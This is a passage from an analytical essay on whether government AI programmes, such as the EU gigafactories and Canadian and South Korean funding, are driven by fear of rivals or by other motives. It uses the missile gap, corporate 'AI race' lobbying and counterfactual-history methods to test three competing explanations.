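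In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives innovation, competitiveness and technological independence as the reasons. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four sites would each have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips and three would each have at least 100,000, a total of at least 600,000. Governments would promise to buy computing time so that private investors could count on a customer, but they would not own the sites.

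EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, von der Leyen said afterwards that the EU was mobilising about €30 billion for the gigafactories and that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion. The €500 billion includes chip manufacturing and AI models as well as computing, as Report's *Costa* (2026) explains. It is an estimate of what Europe needs, and the Commission has not yet proposed how to pay for it.

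Up to €10 billion of the €30 billion would come from the EU and national governments, and the hope is that private investors will provide the other €20 billion. Open Future found that the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. That would bring firm public money to about €2 billion, or 7 percent of the total. The rest of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have not agreed.

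The European Commission had expected four or five proposals for AI gigafactories and received 77, covering 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). This looks like Canada's regional lobbying on a larger scale. Companies have since become less enthusiastic. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports doubts about whether enough European companies will rent computing power to train their own models.

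The programme is also late. The Commission once hoped to choose the sites by the end of 2025. It has moved the deadline for bids to build the large sites from 12 November 2026 to 3 December, and then to 30 December, the date given in El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that member states had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts. Kennedy, by contrast, took five weeks to go from asking about space programmes to requesting a Moon landing. The gigafactories do not look like a response to an emergency, although even an alarmed EU might move slowly because so many governments have to agree.

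### Whether sovereign AI is a response to a threat

Critics can object that many of these programmes respond to a threat, though not a military one. Sovereign AI means AI capacity that a state controls itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on foreign suppliers. A government that wants it presumably fears what those suppliers, or the states behind them, might do. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, introduces the gigafactories by noting that the EU relies on other countries for over 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

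Canada shows how a government's reasons for funding AI can change. When Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national strategy in June 2026, he warned that dependence on foreign suppliers created "real risks", according to *Canada launches 'AI for All Strategy' to boost sovereignty, create jobs* (Aydogan, 2026). He said foreign entities could obtain Canadian data and tilt the market against Canadian companies. The strategy began with C$2.7 billion, more than 20 times the sum announced in 2017. According to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), the government added plans in November for 500 megawatts of "sovereign" computing capacity, and its budget highlighted an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in the Canadian AI company Cohere.

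Canada would probably have increased its AI spending even without its new worries about sovereignty, because AI grew from a largely academic subject in 2017 into a huge industry by 2026. In 2021, when its aims were still talent and commercial use, Canada had already budgeted up to C$443.8 million over ten years.

Even the sovereign projects have ordinary economic motives. Gowling WLG links the computing plan to a shortage caused by large technology companies, which have bought so much capacity that smaller Canadian companies struggle to get any. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, complained that Canada plants the seed and "someone else harvests it", leaving the country without the intellectual property or the company headquarters. Canadian executives had made much the same complaint about the 2017 strategy.

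If every foreign supplier were completely reliable, Canada would have little reason to insist on domestic control of its computing, and the EU could rent more of its capacity from American companies. But Canada would still want to train researchers and keep its start-ups, and both would still want AI in their hospitals and factories. Fear of dependence therefore seems to affect what form these programmes take more than whether they exist. It probably also makes them larger, since building data centres costs far more than funding professors.

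This fear also differs from the fear that a rival will gain a dangerous lead. Canada and most EU members are allies of the United States, and they worry as customers of its companies. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow down would not reassure them, but guaranteed access to chips and models might. They also do not always try to escape their dependence. El Derecho reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to help equip the gigafactories. The EU would be unlikely to plan to fill its sovereign data centres with American chips if it regarded the United States as a dangerous rival.

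A further objection is that these countries are copying others that had already begun a race. Faveri and Bhasin find that strategies have grown more alike since 2020, and they think that later ones took their language from Canada, China and Finland. If so, governments could have copied these strategies without fearing a rival, since Canada and Finland were not contending for world leadership and even China's 2017 plan set targets for the size of its AI industry. The gigafactories support the objection better, because Foo, in *EU aims for seven AI gigafactories with €10 billion plan*, describes them as part of an effort to close the gap with the United States and China. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues add that calls for sovereignty can feed an arms race, since every country that wants its own AI has to compete for the same computing resources.

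### How large programmes become without a rival

Most of the programmes in the table cost 0.02 percent of national output a year or less, at most one-twentieth of the share spent on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. South Korea is the exception. In November 2025 President Lee Jae-myung proposed spending 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, which is three times the previous year's figure and matches Apollo's share of national output.

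The comparison overstates South Korea's effort, because its figure covers everything from training workers to putting AI in factories, while Apollo had a single goal. Rivalry also probably plays some part in the spending. Lee told parliament that a country one day late in the age of AI would fall a generation behind. South Korea aims to join the top three because the United States and China already hold the first two places. It might have spent much less if those two had not been racing, although it could want a share of the industry without seeing either as an enemy.

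Medical research is the best American evidence that a government will spend heavily on research without a rival. The National Institutes of Health spend about 0.16 percent of national output a year, far more than any AI programme in the table except those of South Korea and perhaps Saudi Arabia. But Congress built that budget over decades, and the money is spread across tens of thousands of separate projects. If AI funding grew as gradually and was spread as widely, it could become very large without becoming a crash programme.

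Crash programmes do not always need a rival state either. In 2020 the US government committed more than $10 billion to Operation Warp Speed, which backed several kinds of COVID-19 vaccine at once and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. Legislators and officials accepted the waste because people were already dying and each month of delay would clearly mean more deaths. The prospect of economic growth and better public services from AI gives them much less reason to pay extra for speed.

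## The view that the threat is mainly a justification

According to the third view, officials, armed services or companies usually want a large AI programme first, perhaps for the budget or the contracts, and then look for a rival that makes it sound urgent. If they want the programme quickly, they have a reason to find a threat, because growth and better public services may rarely persuade a legislature to pay extra for speed. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

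If this view is right, the rival's behaviour should matter little to the programme's supporters. In the Lantern example, a ministry that wanted the computing centre for the jobs would cite the neighbour as a threat if it looked dangerous, and some other state if it did not.

### How threat inflation works

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports, even if the exaggerated claim later turns out to be true. An honest estimate that later proves wrong is not threat inflation.

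This view does not require anyone to lie. Suppose Lantern's ministry asks an analyst how much computing power the neighbour's army has. The neighbour keeps this secret, so she has to guess how many sites there are, how many chips each one holds, how good the chips are and how much of the time they run. If she plays safe by doubling her best guess for each, her answer will be sixteen times her best estimate, although no single step looks unreasonable. She has good reason to play safe, because an inquiry will blame her if she guesses too low and the neighbour attacks, whereas if she guesses too high, the country wastes money and may never find out. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, likewise assumed the worst about Germany when he lacked firm intelligence.

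The people who know most about a rival may also benefit when others fear it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares lobbying by AI companies with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. For example, the company hoping to build Lantern's computing centre might employ the only engineers who can assess the neighbour's chips. The centre would cost each of the country's 30 million citizens about $100 a year, which is too little to make paying for a second opinion worthwhile for most of them.

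AI capabilities are also harder to measure than weapons because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count them the way they count planes or missiles. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes promises about AGI as "deep hype" because they concern a future so distant and vague that nobody can test them now. Warnings about a rival's AGI are just as hard to test, which benefits those who make them.

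### The missile gap

The best-known case of an exaggerated threat began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States. It launched Sputnik in October. American intelligence agencies then forecast a rapid Soviet build-up. Politicians called the difference between this forecast and the smaller American plans the "missile gap", and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

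The table shows how far off the forecasts were. Its figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) and a later estimate in the department's historical records.

| When estimated | By whom | Soviet ICBMs ready in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs ready in 1963 |
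|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Agencies jointly | as many as 500 | no figure |
| February 1960 | Agencies jointly | 140–200 | no figure |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| September 1961 | Agencies jointly | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | about 50 | about 250 |
| October 1963 | Agencies jointly | 4 | 105–120 |

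The four launchers in the last row are those the Soviet Union built outside its test range for its bulky first ICBM, the only type it had in service in 1961. The United States had dozens of ICBMs by then, so the gap was in America's favour.

The agencies shared their evidence, so they must have disagreed about how to read it. The Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, expected 200 Soviet launchers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected 50. Self-interest may explain that difference, but it doesn't explain why even the Army and Navy, which had reason to guess low, expected about twelve times too many.

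Secrecy explains much of the rest. American analysts could detect Soviet test flights, but they could not watch the factories or most possible launch sites. They decided that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles did not mean there were none. In a draft briefing note from February 1961, Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote of the evidence on missile numbers that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". The agencies gave numbers anyway because the danger seemed too great to leave out. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the problem worse by pretending to have a large force.

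*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's study for the CIA, calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and much of the missile gap does seem to have been honest error. The way officials treated contrary evidence is a stronger sign of inflation. In April 1960 an intelligence working group concluded that the test range was the only operational Soviet ICBM site, yet the joint forecast barely changed before the presidential election that November. In September 1961, when better intelligence led the other agencies to cut their figure to 10–25, the Air Force insisted on about 50, arguing partly that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy implied a large force.

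The American missile programme was under way before August 1957, so the alarm did not start it, but the alarm did speed up spending. Bird and Bird describe new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The build-up continued after the alarm ended, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. This is what one would expect under the third view, because the Air Force still wanted missiles after the gap had disappeared. However, planners who sincerely believed in the threat might also have kept building, since the agencies expected the Soviet force to grow and by late 1963 it had more than 100 launchers.

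### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the top recommendation in the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of Helberg's claim. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending the American programme, and none supported the claim. The commission had described China's ambition to lead the world in AI, but a country can want that without trying to build AGI. Lovely also found basic mistakes, including several references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Lovely compared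 the episode to the missile gap.

The commissioners may have had evidence that they did not publish, and their mistakes look more like carelessness than an attempt to sell the programme. Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, and relied partly on a Chinese plan from 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Still, the commission asked Congress to pay for a response to a danger that it had not documented, which fits the definition of threat inflation. Two years later there is no sign that Congress has funded the programme, so invoking China does not always work as well as Sacks suggests.

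### Who promotes the idea of a race

As early as 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. It could discourage cooperation and careful safety work, and push governments into a race they might otherwise have avoided.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The argument is narrower than the title suggests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI could plausibly give its leading developer a permanent advantage. In an essay for The Wire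 China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke also accept that the two countries will compete over AI for now. They dispute that China has joined a race to AGI, and think American companies are running that race against one another and using China as the excuse.

A third paper, *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the history of the idea since 2017 and looks at technology companies as "power brokers" between the two countries. It compares what companies and their allies said about China with the policies they wanted, from military partnerships to lighter regulation, and concludes that the industry used the race to advance all of these. Transformer's article, which one of the paper's four authors wrote, gives many of the examples.

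Some of the examples involve public money. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned of China's progress and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Two military contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, pressed for larger AI budgets to counter China while winning contracts, including a $249 million deal for Scale in 2022. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

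These examples show that the people warning about China often had something to gain, but not that the Pentagon would have spent less without those warnings. AI improved rapidly in those years, and the armed forces might have bought more of it anyway. A stronger test would compare funding requests that mentioned China with similar requests that did not.

Much of the other lobbying was about regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 advice on the White House's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

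Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether the sacrifice would help. It would make sense only if a lead lasted, rules slowed companies down a great deal, and moving faster made the country safer overall, and Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Abiri thinks the idea survives because companies prefer to avoid oversight and politicians like a simple story. Each country's deregulation also gives the other a reason to follow, so both become less safe.

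Lobbying against regulation shows that companies find the Chinese threat a useful argument, but it is weak evidence about state-led programmes. A government can drop a safety law without spending anything, and a company that wants less government interference may not want a government-run Manhattan Project for AI. But companies can want public money as well as freedom from regulation. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

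The race has also been used to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration limited sales of advanced chips to China to stay ahead. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, argued that America would win if the world used its technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to develop its own. If the same threat supports both policies, something else must explain the choice between them. Sincere people can disagree about how to meet a threat, but each policy also had corporate support. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese model makers, wanted tighter controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, wanted looser ones.

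It seems to matter little whether China is ahead or behind. In a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that America had to keep its lead. *Is China about to win the AI race* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted a Chinese victory and partly blamed export restrictions. He then revised this to say China was "nanoseconds behind".

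### A useful threat can still be real

Even if Altman or Huang profits from talk of a race, China may still pose a threat, and some people with no chips or models to sell also take the competition seriously. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and the other between superpowers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls China America's principal competitor in AI and attributes China's rise to industrial policy, strong companies, plentiful data and a large scientific workforce.

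The comparison with the missile gap is weakest on the quality of evidence, because Americans could not inspect Soviet missiles but can download and test many Chinese models. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Tests of released models may miss what companies have not released, but they are far better evidence than analysts had in 1960. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that China was pursuing everything from chips to applications, but that AGI was not its policymakers' goal. A government could therefore have good reason to worry about Chinese AI even if the commission was wrong about a race to AGI.

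American officials have also accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of taking a short cut through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

If distillation is the main reason for the narrowing gap, the United States has more reason to fear that China will catch up than that China will overtake it, because copying a stronger model helps a company more with catching up than with getting ahead. A crash programme would also be an odd response, since each better American model would give Chinese companies a better one to copy. Protecting the models would address the problem more directly. The threat can therefore be real and still be a weak reason for a crash programme.

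### Telling fear from salesmanship

A minister who fears a rival can give the same speech as one who only uses the threat as a justification. Private records are the obvious place to look for better evidence, such as the recording of Kennedy telling Webb that he was not that interested in space. These records can take a long time to appear. A CIA official wrote the agency's history of the missile gap in 1968, and the agency released it in 2005. On a similar timetable, historians would read the equivalent account of today's AI policy in the 2060s.

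For now, the closest substitute is what officials tell reporters in confidence. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. This suggests the worry was real, although officials may also tailor what they say in confidence to influence reporters.

Officials' motives are easier to judge when they accept a loss to pursue a policy. The Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022 cost American companies sales and brought the government no money for AI. Officials who needed China only as an argument for spending had little reason to impose them. The Trump administration's behaviour is harder to explain by fear of China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasts the slogan on the cover of the administration's AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", with the decision to resume sales of some Nvidia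 chips to China. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 with conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington was not consistently racing. But Sacks may have been sincere in arguing for keeping China on American chips, so the sales do not prove that the talk of a race was empty.

Companies could be tested in a similar way. One that really expects China to steal its models and gain a decisive advantage should spend heavily on protecting them, even where no customer or official will notice. Investments are harder to interpret. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a reason to encourage AI spending, but a sincere believer in rapid AI progress might also start one. In either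 case, we can't infer from the fund what he believes about China.

Dates and reactions to good news can also help show whether a threat is mainly a justification. Suppose the plans for Lantern's computing centre date from 2024, but the first intelligence report about the neighbour arrived in 2026. Fear of the neighbour cannot have inspired the plans, though it may be why they were funded. Suppose also that a secret study in 2028 finds that the neighbour has 1,000 advanced chips, not the 100,000 ministers had feared. A sincere ministry would reconsider the centre or at least tell parliament. If the ministry instead hid the study and kept warning about the neighbour, it would seem much more likely to be using the threat as a justification.

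Even if the ministry was cynical, parliament might still have paid for Lantern out of fear. To find out, historians would need the private papers of the members who voted for it as well as the ministry's.

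## Where the views part, and how counterfactual history tests them

Speeches cannot settle which of the three views is right, so it is more useful to look for situations where the views predict different outcomes.

### Four tests

We can ask whether a programme would have begun without the rival, whether it stops when the threat fades, whether a different rival would have had the same effect, and whether states without a rival start similar programmes. The table shows the answers to expect under each view.

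| | Governments need a rival | Governments would fund AI anyway | The threat is mainly a justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun without the rival? | No, or far smaller | Yes, perhaps later or in another form | Yes, if supporters found another argument that worked |
| Stops when the threat fades? | Stops or shrinks | Continues while the other benefits last | Continues, and supporters look for a new threat |
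| Would a substitute rival have served? | Only one that looked as dangerous | No rival was needed | Yes, almost any plausible enemy |
| Do states without a rival do the same? | No | Yes, if they can afford it | Yes, where somebody powerful stands to gain |

People who think governments would fund AI without a rival and people who think the threat is mainly a justification both expect a programme to survive the loss of its rival, but they disagree about how officials would then defend it. If relations between Washington and Beijing improved and American officials began citing Russia to defend the same AI budget, the threat would look like a justification, because officials who already had other good reasons for the budget would not need a new rival.

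Ministers may finish Lantern's computing centre only because it is half built, so a programme that outlives its threat is weaker evidence than it seems that programmes can do without one. There is better evidence that a programme needed a threat if it ends soon after the threat does, although something else may have changed at the same time. The Texas collider project, for example, ended after both the Soviet collapse and a large rise in its expected cost.

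The comparison with other states depends on what counts as "the same". Many governments fund AI without naming an enemy, but most of them spend too little for us to learn anything about crash programmes from their example.

Historians can look up whether a programme stopped and what other states did, but not whether it would have begun without its rival or with a different one, because those events never happened.

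### Why claims about causes need imagined cases

Anyone who says that a rival caused a programme is also making a claim about what would have happened without the rival, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991). Fearon starts from the statistical rule that an analyst's "degrees of freedom" are the number of cases, minus the number of possible causes, minus one. With one programme and one possible cause, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is too few to support any conclusion, so the analyst has to add cases. Where experiments are impossible, Fearon sees only two ways to do this. The analyst can find real programmes that resemble the first but had no rival, or imagine the same programme without one.

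Nobody can observe an imagined programme. Real programmes can be observed, but a country without a rival may also be smaller or poorer. Comparing real cases also requires counterfactuals. Milner and Solstad found that technologies spread faster when power was more evenly divided among states. To read this as cause and effect, we have to assume that the other influences on adoption would not have been systematically different if power had been more evenly divided in a given year.

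Comparisons of real cases use how often the cause and the effect occur together as evidence, while imagined cases rely on general principles and historical facts that make one outcome more believable than another. Fearon's main example is Stephen Van Evera's argument that a "cult of the offensive" helped to cause the First World War. European leaders in 1914 believed whoever attacked first would have a great advantage. Van Evera imagines the same leaders recognising how strong defence really was, and assumes they would have acted sensibly on that belief. They would then have been in less of a hurry to mobilise, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small.

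To show that one cause mattered more than another, we have to imagine at least two cases. To show that fear of the neighbour did more to bring about Lantern than lobbying by universities, we would have to imagine parliament with the fear but no lobbying, then with the lobbying but no fear, and argue that Lantern was more likely in the first case.

Not everything an event depended on should be called its cause. Pascal suggested that history would have gone differently if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, because Mark Antony might not have fallen in love with her. Fearon points out that even if the First World War would not have happened without that nose, the nose did not make the war any more likely than countless other possible futures, whereas the belief in attacking first did. By the same reasoning, Apollo might never have happened if Kennedy's parents had not met, but we would not call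 their meeting a cause of the Moon landing.

### Six criteria for a good counterfactual

In 1996 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and Aaron Belkin, a political scientist, proposed six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments. The examples in the table are new, and most of them use Lantern.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | State exactly what changes and what follows | "Without the 2026 intelligence report, parliament would have refused the computing centre" is clear; "without the neighbour, everything would have been different" is not |
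| Logical consistency, or cotenability | The imagined change must fit with everything held fixed | Lantern cannot use the neighbour's chips if the neighbour never made any |
| Historical consistency, or minimal rewrite | Change as few known facts as possible | Lose one intelligence report; do not abolish the neighbour's AI industry |
| Theoretical consistency | Rely on well-supported theories | Five firms that each stand to lose $1 billion are unlikely to stay silent |
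| Statistical consistency | Fit known statistical patterns | "No government plans for AI without an enemy" sits badly with the 59 of 74 national strategies that do not list security as a goal |
| Projectability | The reasoning must have consequences that someone can check elsewhere | If fear of the neighbour would win votes for Lantern, it should also win votes for other defence bills |

The minimal-rewrite rule keeps the imagined world close enough to the real one for us to reason about it. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives the American presidential election of 2000 as a good example, because a few disputed ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a bad example, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the effect on the Cold War.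 For the same reason, we learn little by asking what Washington would spend on AI if China had never industrialised. It is easier to work out what Congress would have done if DeepSeek had released its cheap models a year later.

Levy adds that a seemingly small change can be a large one in practice. We can easily imagine a leader choosing an option that was overlooked because a message went astray. If the leader rejected the option as too expensive or politically dangerous, we also have to imagine circumstances in which it wasn't.

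Virmajoki (2020) disputes the rule in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, arguing that a cause is still a cause even if imagining history without it takes a far-fetched story. But Virmajoki agrees that far-fetched stories are hard to judge, because there may be no similar cases to compare them with.

Cotenability is harder to satisfy. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, and supposed that inventors would have developed the car sooner to replace them. Jon Elster, a social theorist, objected that a country with the technology to build cars could also have built the railways that Fogel's scenario excluded. Levy mentions a possible repair, which is that laws, finance or political pressure might have blocked railways without blocking cars.

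Fearon thinks critics often misuse this kind of objection. A critic who says that railways were bound to appear also has to name something else that would have been different without them, and show that it would have changed the result. The political scientist Scott Sagan did this in his reply to Van Evera's argument about 1914. He argued that if the great powers had planned only for defence, they could not have made believable threats to protect their allies, which might have led to other wars.

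A counterfactual about AI has the same difficulty, even if it keeps China's AI industry and removes only American officials' fear of it. There would have to be a reason the same Chinese models didn't alarm them, such as much friendlier relations with Beijing. Those relations might change American AI spending in other ways, for example by making it easier to share research costs.

The criteria about theory and statistics would rule out almost everything if applied strictly. Levy notes that international relations has very few established laws, and would also accept documents and case studies as evidence. Virmajoki similarly argues that rejecting every theory with disputed statistics would leave none to reason with.

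### When removing a cause changes nothing

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were present and each would have been enough alone. Suppose this was true of Lantern, and parliament would have funded it either out of fear of the neighbour or to please the universities and builders who lobbied for it. If we take away only the fear or only the lobbying, Lantern still exists, so each cause looks irrelevant when we test it alone. Yet Lantern would not exist if we took away both.

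John Mueller's explanation of why the major powers have not fought each other since 1945 has this form. He argues that the memory of the Second World War, the superpowers' contentment with what they had, Soviet ideology and the fear of another huge conventional war would have kept the peace even without the nuclear weapons that many people credit. If so, the bomb was unnecessary, but it might still have been enough by itself. Fearon points out that we cannot settle the matter from earlier history, because no state had nuclear weapons before 1945.

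One remedy is to remove both causes at once. Another is to ask about the programme's timing, scale and form as well as whether it would have existed, since two causes rarely produce identical programmes. Fear alone might have given Lantern a larger military centre and no university money, while lobbying alone might have given it 20 university laboratories and no military centre. Even in an overdetermined case, we may be able to say which cause explains which part of the budget.

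History can also reach the same outcome despite an imagined change. In February 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and the United States escalated the war in Vietnam. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that Pleikus were like streetcars, because anyone who missed one could catch the next. If the attack had failed, another would soon have given Washington the same reason to escalate. Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist, calls later events that undo an imagined change "second-order counterfactuals".

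Apollo is a good test case. If a technical fault had delayed Gagarin's flight by a month, the American astronaut Alan Shepard would have become the first person in space with his short flight on 5 May 1961, and Kennedy might have felt less need for a race to the Moon. But Shepard did not orbit the Earth, and no American did until February 1962. The Soviet Union would probably still have put the first person into orbit, and Kennedy could have faced much the same embarrassment that summer. The delay might only have postponed the Moon decision by a few months.

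People's actions may also return history to its original course after a counterfactual change. Lebow argues that if the assassin had missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, the First World War would probably not have happened, because by 1917 Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt more defensive plans. Levy replies that German leaders could foresee this and would have had strong reason to start a war before then. A government that expects a rival to overtake it may likewise start an AI programme early, even if no particular event has alarmed it.

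### How experts judge alternative histories

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was likelier than it seemed beforehand, and experts also have theories to protect. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock and colleagues (1998) presented professional observers of world politics with small changes to past events that would have led to different outcomes. The experts tended to reject changes that threatened their preferred explanation of the past. They more readily accepted changes that let them say their own failed forecasts had almost been right. Both tendencies were strongest among people who most wanted simple, definite answers.

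In experiments published in 2001, Tetlock and Lebow found a different problem. They asked specialists to judge how likely a peaceful or a violent ending to the Cuban missile crisis had been on each day of October 1962 that the crisis lasted. Some specialists considered all the violent endings together, while others considered them in separate groups, according to whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread, killed fewer or more than 100 people, and involved nuclear weapons. Those who considered separate groups judged violence likelier overall, although the groups covered the same endings. Tetlock and Lebow found a similar effect when they asked about the rise of Western power.

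It is easy to judge an outcome more likely just because you have considered specific ways it could happen. A historian might give "some kind of war" a 10 percent chance, then think about four particular wars and give each 5 percent, for a total of 20 percent. Similarly, a writer who describes six ways Lantern could have gone ahead without the neighbour will make that outcome sound more likely than a writer who describes none. Checking that the chances of all possible outcomes add up to 100 percent catches the arithmetic error, but it doesn't determine which estimate was better.

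### Objections from historians

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games". As Levy summarises the complaint, people who write them choose arbitrarily which event to change, can only speculate about what would have followed, and tend to reach the conclusion they wanted. The historian Richard Evans took up the last point in *Altered Pasts* (2013) and found wishful thinking throughout the genre. Counterfactuals about AI could easily have the same problem, since a critic of the race can imagine a China that would have welcomed American restraint, and a supporter can imagine one that would have used it to win.

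Lebow replied in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) that ordinary historical explanations face the same difficulties to a lesser degree. They also depend on assumptions, on a chain of reasoning from cause to effect, and on how well both fit the evidence. Lebow defended counterfactuals but found serious faults in two then-recent histories that relied heavily on them.

Levy points out that Carr himself called history a study of causes, and that a claim about causes usually implies that something would have been different without them. To answer the charge of speculation, Levy recommends keeping the counterfactual story short. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole has about a 33 percent chance of being right. With two steps, the chance is 64 percent.

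Levy recommends guarding against wishful thinking by judging competing counterfactuals by the same criteria. Careful work sometimes finds that history would not easily have gone another way. Frank Harvey, for example, studied the beliefs of Al Gore and his likely advisers and concluded that a President Gore would probably also have invaded Iraq. Levy objects to Evans's definition of a counterfactual as a change that leads to a different outcome because it would exclude Harvey's finding.

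These replies are good reasons to use the method, but they do not guarantee agreement. Lebow and Levy both accept such criteria but disagree about 1914.

### If Truman had waited to build the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly on the bomb. Some scientists and politicians wanted the United States to respond with a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, which might be 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. American scientists had already worked on the theory at low priority for seven years, and the physicist Edward Teller had long championed the idea. His early support fits the view that supporters want a programme first and find the threat later, but the proposal got a serious hearing only after the Soviet test.

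The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super, a hydrogen bomb, within five years, but unanimously advised against such an effort. Most members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. If the Soviet Union built and used one anyway, they wrote, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi preferred to tie the decision to a worldwide pledge not to develop the weapon, and expected that the United States could detect a test by anyone who broke it. Supporters of the Super replied that giving it up would make the United States a second-class power at best. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that work on it would go ahead.

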